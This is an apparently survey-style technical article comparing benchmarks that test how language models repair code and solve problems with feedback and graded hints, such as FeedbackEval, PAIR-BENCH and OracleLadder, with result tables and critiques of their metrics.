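A live test needs a simulator to comment on every failed program. CodeLlama-7B failed so often that a single run required 15,905 comments from GPT-4o, which cost $215. Han and colleagues therefore made a static version, ConvCodeBench, from CodeLlama-7B's stored conversations. At each turn, the model under test receives the problem, the program that CodeLlama-7B wrote at that turn and the stored feedback on it, and writes a revision. The next turn starts from CodeLlama-7B's next program, whatever the tested model wrote, so researchers can run all ten turns at once without a simulator.

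They deliberately built the static test from a weak model's conversations. When they used GPT-4's conversations instead, its programs needed so little repair that nearly every model scored about the same. With all tests and expert comments, recall ranged only from 92.9 to 94.6. CodeLlama-7B scored 93.6, compared with 55.2 when it revised its own programs.

The static version based on CodeLlama-7B covers five of the nine combinations. Across these, its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.99 with the live ranking, where 1 means the same order. That is good enough to sort a mixed group of strong and weak models, but it can hide changes among models of similar strength. With all the tests and expert comments, live recall was 92.5 for GPT-4, 88.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 86.2 for GPT-4o. The static version reversed this order, with recall of 83.1, 84.2 and 84.7 respectively.

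The reversal makes sense because GPT-4 did well in the live test by continuing to repair its own programs until they worked, and the static version doesn't test that. Each turn there is a separate exercise in correcting someone else's code, so no model has to recover from its own mistakes, avoid repeating a failed repair or build on an earlier revision.

### Problems with details missing

In ConvCodeWorld, the model always has the full problem statement, but people who ask a model for code often leave out important details and supply them later. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) imitated this by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to shorten each problem to one sentence. A second copy of Claude played the user, with access to the full problem and a correct solution.

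One problem asks how long a passenger in a given seat waits for lunch while two flight attendants move through a plane. The short version mentions the two attendants but leaves out the order in which they serve the seats, so a model cannot solve the problem reliably without asking or being corrected. After each failed program, the simulated user gives feedback in one of four forms:

- a sentence, such as a remark that the program ignores the serving order
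- a paragraph, which can also describe how the method should change
- code feedback, which quotes faulty lines and supplies replacements
- a rewritten question, no longer than the short version, with better-chosen details

The model sees only its latest program and the latest feedback, and has five steps to find a solution. Pan and colleagues tested ten models on 400 problems from APPS, 70 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and 75 problems from ClassEval, which asks for whole Python classes. They measured the average percentage of tests that a program passed, which gives credit for partly correct programs. The one-attempt column uses the full problem, and the others start from the short version. In the self-critique condition, the model comments on its own work and receives none of the details missing from the short version.

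| Dataset | One attempt, full problem | Self-critique | Sentence | Paragraph | Code | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5 | 3.4 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 28.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9 | 27.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 18.3 |
| ClassEval | 71.4 | 48.3 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 69.3 |

The low self-critique scores confirm that the short problems lacked essential information. Feedback restored much of it, and on APPS and ClassEval, models scored higher with the best form of feedback than they did on the full problem. Since the user had also read a solution, the feedback could include programming advice as well as missing details.

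The best form of feedback varied by dataset, with code feedback leading on APPS and ClassEval and paragraphs leading on LiveCodeBench. Rewritten questions nearly matched the one-attempt score on ClassEval but did worse than self-critique on LiveCodeBench. Pan and colleagues suspect that models sometimes recognized a well-known problem from the rewritten question, which would be harder with LiveCodeBench's newer problems.

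One model also pulled down the average for paragraph feedback on ClassEval. Reka's score fell from 67.0 on the full problem to 10.9 with paragraph feedback. The other nine models averaged 74.2 with paragraph feedback, compared with 71.8 on the full problem.

### How far the rankings moved

Pan and colleagues found that models moved by as many as four ranks between the one-attempt test and the interactive ones, with the largest changes on LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, had the best one-attempt score there, passing 96.1% of tests. With paragraph feedback it passed 74.7% and came fourth, behind Gemma-2-27B, which scored 76.6% in both conditions.

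The researchers measured the overall change in ranking by adding up the number of places each model moved and dividing by the largest possible total. The result is 0 if the order stays the same and 1 if it reverses. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would give about 0.73 on average. The measured distances ranged from 0.04, for sentence feedback on LiveCodeBench, to 0.36, for code feedback and rewritten questions on the same dataset.

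Pan and colleagues' conclusion that relative performance changes radically in interactive tests seems too strong. Even the largest distance between rankings is about half of what chance would produce, and it corresponds to an average move of less than two places. The strongest models mostly stayed near the top, and many of the moves were between models with nearly equal scores. On LiveCodeBench with paragraph feedback, the models in third, fourth and fifth place scored within 2.1 points of each other, and each score had a standard error of about 2.4 points. Another sample of 70 problems could easily have put those three in a different order.

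### Suggested code and what models do with it

The researchers also checked whether each comment gave the right verdict on the program, which they called being directionally correct. Between 77% and 96% of comments did, depending on the dataset and the form of feedback. When feedback came as sentences or paragraphs, a correct verdict made the next program less likely to be worse. But with code feedback, the strongest models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, were more likely to produce a worse program after a correct verdict than after a wrong one.

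The result is less strange than it sounds, because a simulated user can correctly reject a program and still suggest a useless fix. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the program should count circular strings that contain a given pattern. The simulated user rejects it, then recommends replacing a line that looks for the pattern in either a string or two joined copies of it with one that looks only in the joined copies. The two checks are equivalent, because any pattern in the string also appears in the joined copies, so the change would not help. The simulated user ends by admitting that the program needs a more fundamental change.

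Weak models seem to do better with exact replacement lines than with paragraphs of feedback. Gemma-7B, the weakest model, passed 52.4% of the LiveCodeBench tests with replacement lines and 28.5% with paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with paragraphs, at 82.1% against 73.5%. A strong model can write its own repair from a description of the fault, and a narrow instruction may lead it away from a better repair.

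Pan and colleagues also measured how much a model changes its program after feedback, which they call steerability. They counted the characters that differed between one version and the next, and the share of tests whose result flipped between pass and fail. On average, Gemma-7B changed between 212 and 300 characters, depending on the form of feedback, but flipped at most 9.4% of test results, so its edits rarely affected what the program did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed between 156 and 320 characters and flipped between 21% and 31%. It is less clear which form of feedback caused the most editing, because it was paragraphs according to the paper's text, but the highest figures in the appendix are for code feedback.

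### Repairing the same broken programs

In the experiments described so far, a strong model may start with a better program and so receive easier feedback. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by giving every model the same faulty programs to repair. The February 2026 version has 572 tasks from HumanEval, from CoderEval, whose functions depend on other parts of a software project, and from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs reported on GitHub. For the first two sources, the researchers made the faulty programs by swapping operators, asking GPT-4o-mini to insert mistakes and keeping that model's own failed attempts.

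The experiment compared six kinds of feedback. A fixed message says only that the code is wrong. Pylint, a program that inspects Python code without running it, supplies the feedback labeled "compiler". Test results show the failures. GPT-4o-mini writes two kinds of comments, one with access to the reference solution and one without. Mixed feedback combines the fixed message, Pylint's output, the test results and the comments written with the solution. The table gives the average percentage of programs that five models repaired in one turn.

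| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| Comments, solution known | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Test results | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| "The code is wrong" | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Pylint output | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Comments, solution unknown | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

Comments from a model that hadn't seen the solution did worse overall than the fixed message. In one example, a program for checking digital signatures failed because it passed too many arguments to one of its functions. The model removed the extra argument when the test output identified the mismatch, and it also repaired the call when comments written with the solution identified it. When Pylint reported unused arguments, the model made a partial change that left the fault in place. When comments written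 without the solution raised several other possible problems, it added error-handling code but didn't fix the call.

Dai and colleagues then allowed three turns. Most of the improvement came by the second turn, and the gains from Pylint, the fixed message and the uninformed comments soon levelled off. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o rose from 31.0% to 34.5% with uninformed comments and then stopped improving. With informed comments, it rose from 58.4% to 64.2% and then to 65.9%.

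### A replication and a change of language

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the first version of FeedbackEval, which had 394 tasks and four kinds of feedback. Its results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close to the original ones. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the Python programs with test results (originally 61.7%), 57.5% with the fixed message (originally 58.2%), 54.1% with Pylint output (originally 55.6%) and 50.2% with GPT-4o-mini's comments (originally 50.1%).

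The ranking of feedback types changed in an experiment with Java. GPT-4o-mini tried to repair two faulty versions of the program for each of 50 tasks, one with a logical error and one that wouldn't compile. For logical errors, it made 43 repairs with the fixed message and 41 with test results, a difference far too small to be meaningful. For programs that wouldn't compile, it made 47 repairs with the compiler's messages, 46 with the fixed message and 39 with simulated human comments, which did significantly worse than the other two.

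Lalonde and colleagues suggest two reasons why test results performed poorly as feedback. JUnit, the Java testing tool they used, often reports little more than that a check failed, while its Python counterpart gives more detail. GPT-4o-mini also created the faults, converted the tests, wrote the comments and made the repairs, so it may have easily recognized its own kind of mistake. With one small model and 50 tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effects of the testing tool and the choice of faults.

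The value of compiler messages also varies by language. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed by 0.05 on average and helped much more than adding a worked example to the instructions. Rust's compiler gives detailed messages, which models could use even when their first programs were poor. This fits the result from ConvCodeWorld, where Python's compiler rarely reported anything.

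### Which effects recur

Comments from someone who had read the reference solution helped most in every experiment that compared them with other comments. In FeedbackEval, they beat uninformed comments by 10 to 17 points on each dataset. In ELABORATION, the teacher, who had the answers, likewise helped far more than the student did. None of these experiments shows how much of the benefit comes from clear explanation and how much from revealing part of the answer.

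Comments without the solution or test results were unreliable. They did worse than the fixed message in FeedbackEval and in the Java experiment. In MINT, GPT-3.5's success rate fell by 10.4 points when Wang and colleagues used another version of GPT-3.5 as the commentator. A commentator's own score was a poor guide to its usefulness. An instruction-following version of Code Llama scored 19.1 points lower than GPT-3.5 but still raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points. ConvCodeWorld's novice helped weaker models, but it restated real test results, so its comments referred to an actual fault.

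Adding more kinds of feedback tended to help stronger models and was riskier for weaker ones. FeedbackEval gives some support for this on SWE-bench Verified. After three turns, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two strongest models, did two to three points better with mixed feedback than with informed comments alone, while GPT-4o, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 did two to four points worse. Dai and colleagues think that long, varied feedback makes the important part harder to find. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as Llama-3.1-8B's improvement in ConvCodeWorld.

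The usefulness of test results and the best way to word a comment depended more on the dataset. Test results came within about one point of informed comments on CoderEval but were almost 11 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. In the Java experiment, they did no better than the fixed message. The ranking of paragraphs, code feedback and rewritten questions changed from one dataset to the next.

Models often ranked differently with feedback than with a single attempt, but the size of the change depended on the test. Expert comments in ConvCodeWorld moved some models by six or seven places out of 17, while Pan and colleagues measured an average move of less than two places out of ten. In FeedbackEval, where every model was given the same faulty programs to repair, DeepSeek-R1 came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet second and GPT-4o third with all six kinds of feedback. Most of the models in these comparisons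 date from 2023 to early 2025. The newest in FeedbackEval, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, repaired every HumanEval program after three turns of mixed feedback, so comparing the kinds of feedback on stronger models would require harder tasks.

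## Experiments that change how much a hint reveals

Comments from someone who has read the solution help models most, but they vary greatly in how much they reveal. A comment might say only that the output is too large, or it might name the line to change. In July 2026, Le and colleagues published PAIR-BENCH, a benchmark that controls this with a six-level scale of hint depth. It starts with the vaguest hint and gives a more specific one only if the model's repair fails, so its scores can reflect how much help a model needed.

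### Six levels of hint

The 440 tasks in PAIR-BENCH are Python programs that people submitted to Codeforces and that the site rejected for wrong answers. Le and colleagues chose programs of 15 to 80 lines that passed between 10% and 55% of the tests, on problems with more than 100 tests. The model receives the problem and the faulty program and first tries to repair it without help. If the result fails any hidden test, the model gets up to ten turns with hints, and at each turn it can see all earlier hints and attempts.

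GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, writes the hints. It also produced the reference solutions by repairing each submission, while seeing the failing tests, until the program passed them all, so it could solve every task.

The table paraphrases the examples that Le and colleagues give for a program that handles repeated values incorrectly.

| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
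| 1 | The symptom | The output is too large, so the program may be counting something extra. |
| 2 | The kind of input that causes it | The failure occurs when the input contains duplicates. |
| 3 | What the program fails to keep track of | The program doesn't remember enough about repeated values as it goes through the list. |
| 4 | Where the fault is | The problem is probably in the loop that updates the count. |
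| 5 | The missing idea | The program must distinguish a value it has seen once from one it has seen several times. |
| 6 | The direction of the repair | Change the update so that repeated values add up instead of overwriting each other. |

Even level 6 hints are not allowed to contain code or pseudocode. To keep the levels distinct, the researchers also limit the information GPT-OSS 120B is given when it writes a hint. For level 2, it is given features of the failing inputs and the wrong outputs, but nothing about where the error is in the program. A check then rejects any hint that reveals information reserved for a higher level, and GPT-OSS 120B writes another.

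Two hints at the same level could concern different faults. PAIR-BENCH therefore sorts the failing tests into groups, called failure scenarios, and bases each hint on one group. Tests belong together if they run the same lines of the reference solution, require the same shape of output (a single value or a grid, for example) and fail in the same way, such as by crashing or running out of time. If this produces too many groups or very small ones, the software stops comparing the lines of code and, if necessary, the shape of the output. Le and colleagues present the groups as a repeatable approximation and do not claim that each one corresponds to a single bug.

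### How the benchmark chooses the next hint

PAIR-BENCH always gives hints for the group with the most failing tests, starting at level 1. If the revised program passes every test in the group, the hints for the next group start one level lower, but never below level 1. If any test still fails, the model gets a hint one level higher for the same group. After three turns on a group, or a failed hint at level 6, the software sets the group aside.

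Suppose a model's unaided attempt at a program passes 80 of 200 hidden tests. The program prints a wrong number in 55 of the 120 failures, leaves out lines of the output in 35, and runs out of time in 30. A session might then go as follows.

| Turn | Targeted group | Hint level | Result | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong number | 1 | Repaired | 135 |
| 2 | Missing lines | 1 | Still failing | 135 |
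| 3 | Missing lines | 2 | Still failing | 135 |
| 4 | Missing lines | 3 | Repaired | 170 |
| 5 | Too slow | 2 | Still failing | 170 |
| 6 | Too slow | 3 | Still failing | 170 |
| 7 | Too slow | 4 | Set aside | 170 |

In the first turn, the model only needs to be told that the output is too large. To fix the missing lines, it needs to be told which inputs cause the failure, and then what the program fails to keep track of. Because the model succeeded at level 3, the hints about speed start at level 2. The model is told that long inputs cause the failure, that the program doesn't store totals it could reuse, and that the problem is probably in the inner loop. Its program is still too slow. No other group is left, so the session ends after seven turns with the program passing 85% of the tests.

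The rule comes from research on tutoring. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes a computer tutor for algebra with five levels of hint. A pupil who succeeded after a level 3 hint got level 2 the next time, and one who asked for more help got level 4. In a trial with 42 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who knew less algebra at the start, as measured by an earlier test, received more specific help on average (a correlation of −0.49). The level of help was therefore some indication of a pupil's ability. However, the pupils decided when to ask for help, unlike the model in PAIR-BENCH.

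### Credit for partial repairs

The program in the example still fails 30 tests, so a pass-or-fail score would give the model nothing for seven turns of work. Le and colleagues instead measure several kinds of progress. After each turn, they calculate

targeted repair = tests in the targeted group that now pass / all tests in that group

broader repair = failing tests outside the group that now pass / all hidden tests

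behavior preservation = 1 − (tests that used to pass and now fail / all hidden tests)

Suppose the first revision had repaired 44 of the 55 tests in its group and 10 of the other 65 failing tests, but had broken 4 tests that used to pass. Targeted repair would be 44/55 = 0.8, broader repair would be 10/200 = 0.05, and behavior preservation would be 1 − 4/200 = 0.98.

Two other scores cover the whole session. The first, gap closure, compares the model's progress with the room it had for improvement:

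gap closure = (best pass rate − pass rate before hints) / (1 − pass rate before hints)

The program in the example went from passing 40% of tests to passing 85%, so its gap closure is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. A program that went from 80% to 95% would get the same score. The formula uses the best pass rate at any turn, so the score doesn't drop if a later revision undoes the progress. In one task that Le and colleagues plot, Google's Gemma 3 27B repaired a substantial part of the program, but its pass rate then fell to 0%.

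Hint efficiency measures how little help the model needed. A repaired group earns 7 minus the level of the hint, from 6 points at level 1 down to 1 point at level 6, and a group the model never repairs earns nothing. The score is the average over all the groups the model attempted. In the example, one group was repaired at level 1, one at level 3 and one was never repaired, so the hint efficiency is (6 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3 out of 6.

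### Results for eight models

The table gives the main results as percentages, except for hint efficiency, which is out of 6. A program counts as fixed only if it passes every hidden test.

| Model | Fixed before hints | Fixed after hints | Targeted repair | Broader repair | Hint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7 | 99.3 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 4.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2 | 95.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 | 3.76 |
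| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9 | 90.9 | 55.9 | 8.4 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8 | 85.5 | 56.1 | 7.1 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7 | 85.9 | 53.5 | 7.6 | 3.21 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 23.0 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 10.3 | 3.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.4 | 79.8 | 49.3 | 8.1 | 3.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 72.0 | 42.6 | 7.8 | 2.76 |

Gemma gained 61.8 points and DeepSeek gained 33.6, but DeepSeek had less room to improve. DeepSeek's unaided attempts left 151 programs broken, and with hints it fixed 148 of them. Gemma fixed 272 of the 395 it had left broken. DeepSeek's near-perfect result is also partly due to the choice of tasks, since the benchmark includes only problems that GPT-OSS 120B solved.

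Hints narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 55.5 points to 27.3 but hardly changed their order. The only change was that GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to sixth, two programs behind Llama and Ministral, which tied. Ranking models by hint efficiency also gives nearly the same order as the unaided score. The main exception is GPT-4o-mini, which moves up to second. Some experiments with other kinds of feedback changed the rankings much more.

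To check whether the gains came only from the extra turns, Le and colleagues let two models revise their programs for the same number of turns without hints. Gemini reached 78.6%, compared with 95.5% with hints, and Qwen reached 57.7%, compared with 90.9%. Hints helped both models, but the extra turns alone account for about 60% of Gemini's total gain and 40% of Qwen's. The researchers didn't report this control for the other six models, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's large improvement came from the hints.

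Broader repair was low for every model, between 7% and 11%. Le and colleagues conclude that most improvements stay within the group that the hint described. That may be true, but the comparison with targeted repair exaggerates it because the two scores have different denominators. In the worked example, a model that fixed all 120 failing tests in the first turn would score 100% on targeted repair but 32.5% on broader repair, because 65 of those tests lie outside the group and the score is divided by all 200 tests. By turn 5, every failing test belongs to the targeted group, so broader repair must be zero. The share of failing tests outside the group that a revision repairs would be a fairer measure of how far a hint's benefits spread.

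The models also differed in how much working code they broke. Behavior preservation was 98.3% for DeepSeek and 90.2% for Gemma, so Gemma's average revision broke about a tenth of all the tests. DeepSeek's pass rate held steady or rose in 91% of its turns, compared with 72% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini needed slightly less specific hints than Qwen to repair a group, but Qwen broke less working code and fixed more programs in the end.

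The final scores depend on how many turns the researchers allow. With 15 turns in total and four per group, Mistral Small fixed 90.2% of the programs instead of 79.8%. With ten turns and only two per group, it fixed 71.8%. The three models in this experiment, Gemini, Llama and Mistral Small, ranked in the same order under every setting and when a different model wrote the hints.

### Controlled and uncontrolled hints

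Controlling the hints makes the test more complicated, so Le and colleagues compared it with a simpler, uncontrolled version, in which GPT-OSS 120B writes a hint at each turn without a set target group or level. Both versions start from the same unaided repairs and allow the same number of turns. The researchers ran each version three times with all eight models.

Uncontrolled hints produced higher scores. On average, Gemini fixed 97.5% of the programs, compared with 95.3% with controlled hints, and Gemma fixed 80.2%, compared with 72.2%. Models also needed fewer turns, with GPT-4o-mini averaging 2.4 instead of 3.7 for the programs it fixed. These results are expected because an uncontrolled hint can describe the whole repair at the first turn, while a controlled one has to begin with the symptom.

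Scores varied less from run to run when hints were controlled. The standard deviation of the final share of fixed programs, averaged over the models, was 0.24 points with controlled hints and 1.46 without. Llama accounts for much of the difference because its uncontrolled runs had a standard deviation of 4.28 points, but the uncontrolled average would still be about 1.1 without it.

Model rankings were also more consistent between runs with controlled hints. Le and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order in both rankings and −1 if all are reversed. Eight models make 28 pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.07. Averaged over four scores, tau between runs was 0.982 with controlled hints and 0.905 with uncontrolled ones. For the final share of fixed programs alone, it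 was 1.000 and 0.857, respectively. A tau of 0.857 means that, on average, two of the 28 pairs switched order between uncontrolled runs.

Controlling hints therefore makes a modest difference to rankings. Uncontrolled hints also separate strong models from weak ones, since most models in this group are several points apart. The perfect agreement in the controlled runs was partly luck, because Llama, Ministral and GPT-4o-mini averaged within 0.4 points of one another. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger reason to control hints is that the researchers then know what help each model received before it succeeded. An uncontrolled score of 97.5% could come from a few remarks about symptoms or from detailed instructions.

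### What the hint level measures

Hint efficiency can be a misleading measure of the least help a model needs. In the worked example, the model repaired the missing lines after a level 3 hint, but it had already received hints at levels 1 and 2 and tried twice. Perhaps a third attempt would have worked with another level 1 hint. The hint level always rises with the number of attempts, so the scores can't separate their effects.

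The starting level also depends on how the model did on earlier groups. Since each group gets only three turns, the first group cannot receive a hint above level 3. If the model fails to repair it, the hints for the next group start at level 3 or higher, and the model can earn at most 4 points there, even if it could have found the fault from the symptom alone. One hard group early on can therefore lower the score for easier groups later. This keeps the session short, but it makes hint efficiency depend partly on the order of the faults.

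The models also get hints on different sets of programs, because each model gets them only on the programs it couldn't fix alone, 151 for DeepSeek and 395 for Gemma. DeepSeek's programs were presumably harder on average, so its lead in hint efficiency probably understates its advantage. Giving every model the same partly repaired programs, as FeedbackEval does, would remove this problem.

### Other ways to grade help

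*RECODE-H* (2025) tests models on research code, with 102 tasks drawn from published papers and their software. A language model plays the researcher and gives feedback over several turns, at five levels of detail. Models did substantially better with more detailed feedback, but as with PAIR-BENCH, that feedback also contains more of the answer.

A designer can also ask for small hints without defining a scale. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated interviewer the reference solution and instructed it to give the least help that would let the model find its mistake. The instruction evidently didn't stop the interviewer from giving away the fix. In one published hint, it tells OpenAI's o3-mini which function to use, which dataset to load, which configuration to choose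 and which file to put the code in, which would be at or beyond level 6 in PAIR-BENCH.

Their 55 tasks are small machine-learning projects, and a task's requirements can depend on one another. In one task, the program must load a set of tweets, clean the text, turn the words into numbers, train a model to recognize positive and negative tweets, and save its accuracy. The score is

score = requirements met whose prerequisites are also met / all requirements

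A program that does everything except clean the text scores 1/5, because the last three steps depend on the cleaning. A plain count of completed steps would give it 4/5.

Hints helped some models much more than others. Rontogiannis and colleagues found that o4-mini started poorly on some kinds of task but finished ahead of every other model when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the hints. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, most models gained little, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse than it had alone. Models improved most on requirements about datasets and the computing environment. The researchers suggest that models often don't know where to find a recent or obscure dataset, which a hint can name.

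Partial credit can also give a wrong answer a high score. In a workplace task from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an AI agent had to work out population figures from images and use them to choose the best set of channels. Without hints, it earned 0.31 of the available credit. When the researchers told it to use the correct figures, it earned 0.62 but chose the channels badly. When they instead suggested the right algorithm, it earned 0.85, but its answer was wrong because it used its own incorrect figures.

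### Testing each level from a fresh start

A better way to find the least help a model needs is to test each level of help separately, so that earlier attempts don't influence later ones. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics with a test called OracleLadder. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each problem's solution and writes a roadmap of intermediate steps, leaving out the last one. The model under test then makes eight independent attempts under each of three conditions: with the problem alone, with the roadmap added, and with both the roadmap and the answer to each of its steps added. The least help it needs is the lowest level at which any attempt succeeds.

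Wang and colleagues used controls to check whether the information in the roadmap mattered. Out of 354 problems, a model trained with rewards for correct steps solved 96 without help and 123 with the correct roadmap. It solved 78 with a roadmap from a different problem and 96 with general advice to break the problem into steps. When the correct roadmap came with answers to the steps, the model solved 119 if the answers were wrong and 140 if they were right. The roadmap therefore helped because it fitted the problem, and correct answers to the steps helped further.

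A small programming trial showed the same pattern. On ten problems from LiveCodeBench, 6.5% of attempts passed without help, 41.2% passed with a roadmap, and 88.8% passed with a roadmap and working helper functions. Since the helper functions are finished parts of the program, the last increase partly reflects having less code to write.

The amount of help changed the comparison between the two strongest models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28.4% of its unaided attempts, compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model from OpenAI. But gpt-oss-20b solved 60.5% of the problems at some level of help, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Part of this lead existed without hints, since gpt-oss-20b solved 45.5% of the problems at least once in eight unaided attempts and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 40.4%. Help then added 15.0 points for gpt-oss-20b and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

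Even with the most generous help, the roadmap and all the intermediate answers, models often failed to solve problems when they could solve every intermediate step by themselves. This happened on 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on which of the six models was tested. Some of these cases were grading errors, and removing those that a review flagged lowers the range to 24% to 37%. In such cases, a scale of hints can show only that the model needs more help than the top level provides.

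OracleLadder counts a problem as solved after one success in eight attempts, which may be luck. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, set a stricter standard for agents that research questions on the web. They give an agent the opening part of a reference solution and look for the smallest share that raises its success rate to a chosen threshold, such as 90%. This is useful for tasks so hard that unaided scores are nearly all zero. On 50 such tasks, AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved two unaided, and WebSailor-V2-30B solved one. On average, AgentFounder needed 22% of the reference solution, WebSailor 28% and DeepSeek-V3.1 35%. The measure can rank agents whose unaided scores are nearly the same, but it assumes that an agent can follow the reference route. An agent that would have taken a different, equally good route may look weaker than it is.

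*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes varying how much a user helps, rather than using only written hints. The agent first runs without a user, and the user then does progressively more, from approving actions to giving advice and sharing the work, until the agent reaches a target success rate. The proposal includes no results. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts hints. Its agents play 36 text versions of escape-room games and receive help whenever they go 50 actions without progress, so every agent finishes and the number of hints becomes part of the score. The count does not reflect how much each hint reveals.

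### When more detail doesn't help

A more specific hint is useful only if it contains something the model lacks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of three AI agents that perceive and communicate in different ways and must work out how to cooperate. It has three levels of hint. The vaguest states general principles, a stronger one describes what the team needs, and the most specific assigns roles and sets out a procedure. None of them raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate above its rate without hints. All three contain the same general advice and nothing about the particular puzzle, so the result fits OracleLadder's finding that general advice to break a problem into steps adds nothing.

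Hints about a particular problem still help recent models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people posted online, and 40 of the 255 in one set came with hints from the puzzle's writer. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on those 40 puzzles by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. Most of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. These drops amount to only four to six puzzles, but accuracy on the puzzles without hints, which were identical in both runs, changed by at most 1.4 points.

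More information can also make a model less likely to succeed. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, gave a model the opening part of another model's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and looked for the shortest part that led to a correct answer. On only 25% to 32% of the problems, the model also succeeded with every longer part. On the rest, it succeeded at one length and failed at a longer one. Chance must explain some of these reversals, but Fan and colleagues also suggest that the extra reasoning can distract the model. In a small example of the same effect from OracleLadder, a model solved 17 of 38 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, when given the roadmap, and 15 when also given the answers to all its steps.

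These reversals are a problem for any rule that stops at the first success. If a model succeeds at level 2 but would have failed at level 3, level 2 is not a threshold above which the model can solve the problem. Testing each level several times, as OracleLadder and *TRACE* do, would reveal this, but it takes many more attempts than adjusting the level during the session.

The amount of help also determines how well a test distinguishes between models. *Graders should cheat* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to split the solutions to hard mathematics and science problems into three hints each. Without hints, the problems were too hard to separate the models well, and with all three they were too easy. GPT-4o did better on the harder problems, while Google's Gemini models made better use of the hints, so the number of hints given can favor one model over another. PAIR-BENCH avoids choosing one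 number for all models by giving each a different amount of help. But by the end of its sessions, the five strongest models had fixed between 85.9% and 99.3% of the programs, and they differed more in the hints they had needed.

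## Controls for extra attempts and extra information

A model that solves more problems after five turns of feedback than in one attempt has had more tries and has received information that wasn't in the problem statement. It may also be good at using feedback, the ability most of these tests are meant to measure. To separate these effects, researchers compare the model's results with controls that give it only extra attempts or only extra information.

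The control for extra attempts lets the model work on the problem without feedback for about as many tokens. Researchers usually count the tokens the model wrote during the conversation and let it write about that many in independent attempts. Matching tokens is fairer than allowing a fixed number of attempts, because a revision may be a few changed lines or a long diagnosis followed by a new program.

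Another control keeps the extra turns but removes the content of the feedback. The model sees its failed program, learns at most that it failed, and tries again. Le and colleagues included turns without hints in PAIR-BENCH, and Pan and colleagues' self-critique condition serves a similar purpose.

The control for information puts everything the model would have learned during the conversation into the first message. If the model then does as well in one attempt as it did in the conversation, the information explains the gain. If it does better, the conversation itself hurt its performance.

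Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems in one attempt and 80 with feedback. It solves 65 when it uses the same number of tokens on independent attempts, and 75 in one attempt when the problem statement includes the content of the feedback. The advantage of feedback is then 30 problems over a single attempt, 15 over independent attempts, and 5 over a single attempt with the added information. The two controls reduce the advantage by 15 and 25 problems, but these reductions can't both be subtracted from 30 because some problems could be solved with either more attempts or more information.

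### Repair against fresh attempts

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) centers on comparing fresh attempts with self-repair, in which a model corrects its own program after seeing a failed test. The model writes several first drafts. If none passes, it explains what went wrong with each draft and writes one or more repairs. The researchers counted every draft and repair as a program and compared the success rate with pass@k for the same number of programs.

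The result depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and one repair of each, 20 programs in all, and its success rate was 1.05 times its pass@20. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its pass@22. More drafts helped consistently, probably because they made it more likely that one was close to correct. More repairs of the same draft rarely helped enough to justify the extra computation. GPT-4's best result on APPS was about 8% above the baseline, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only with the largest numbers of drafts.

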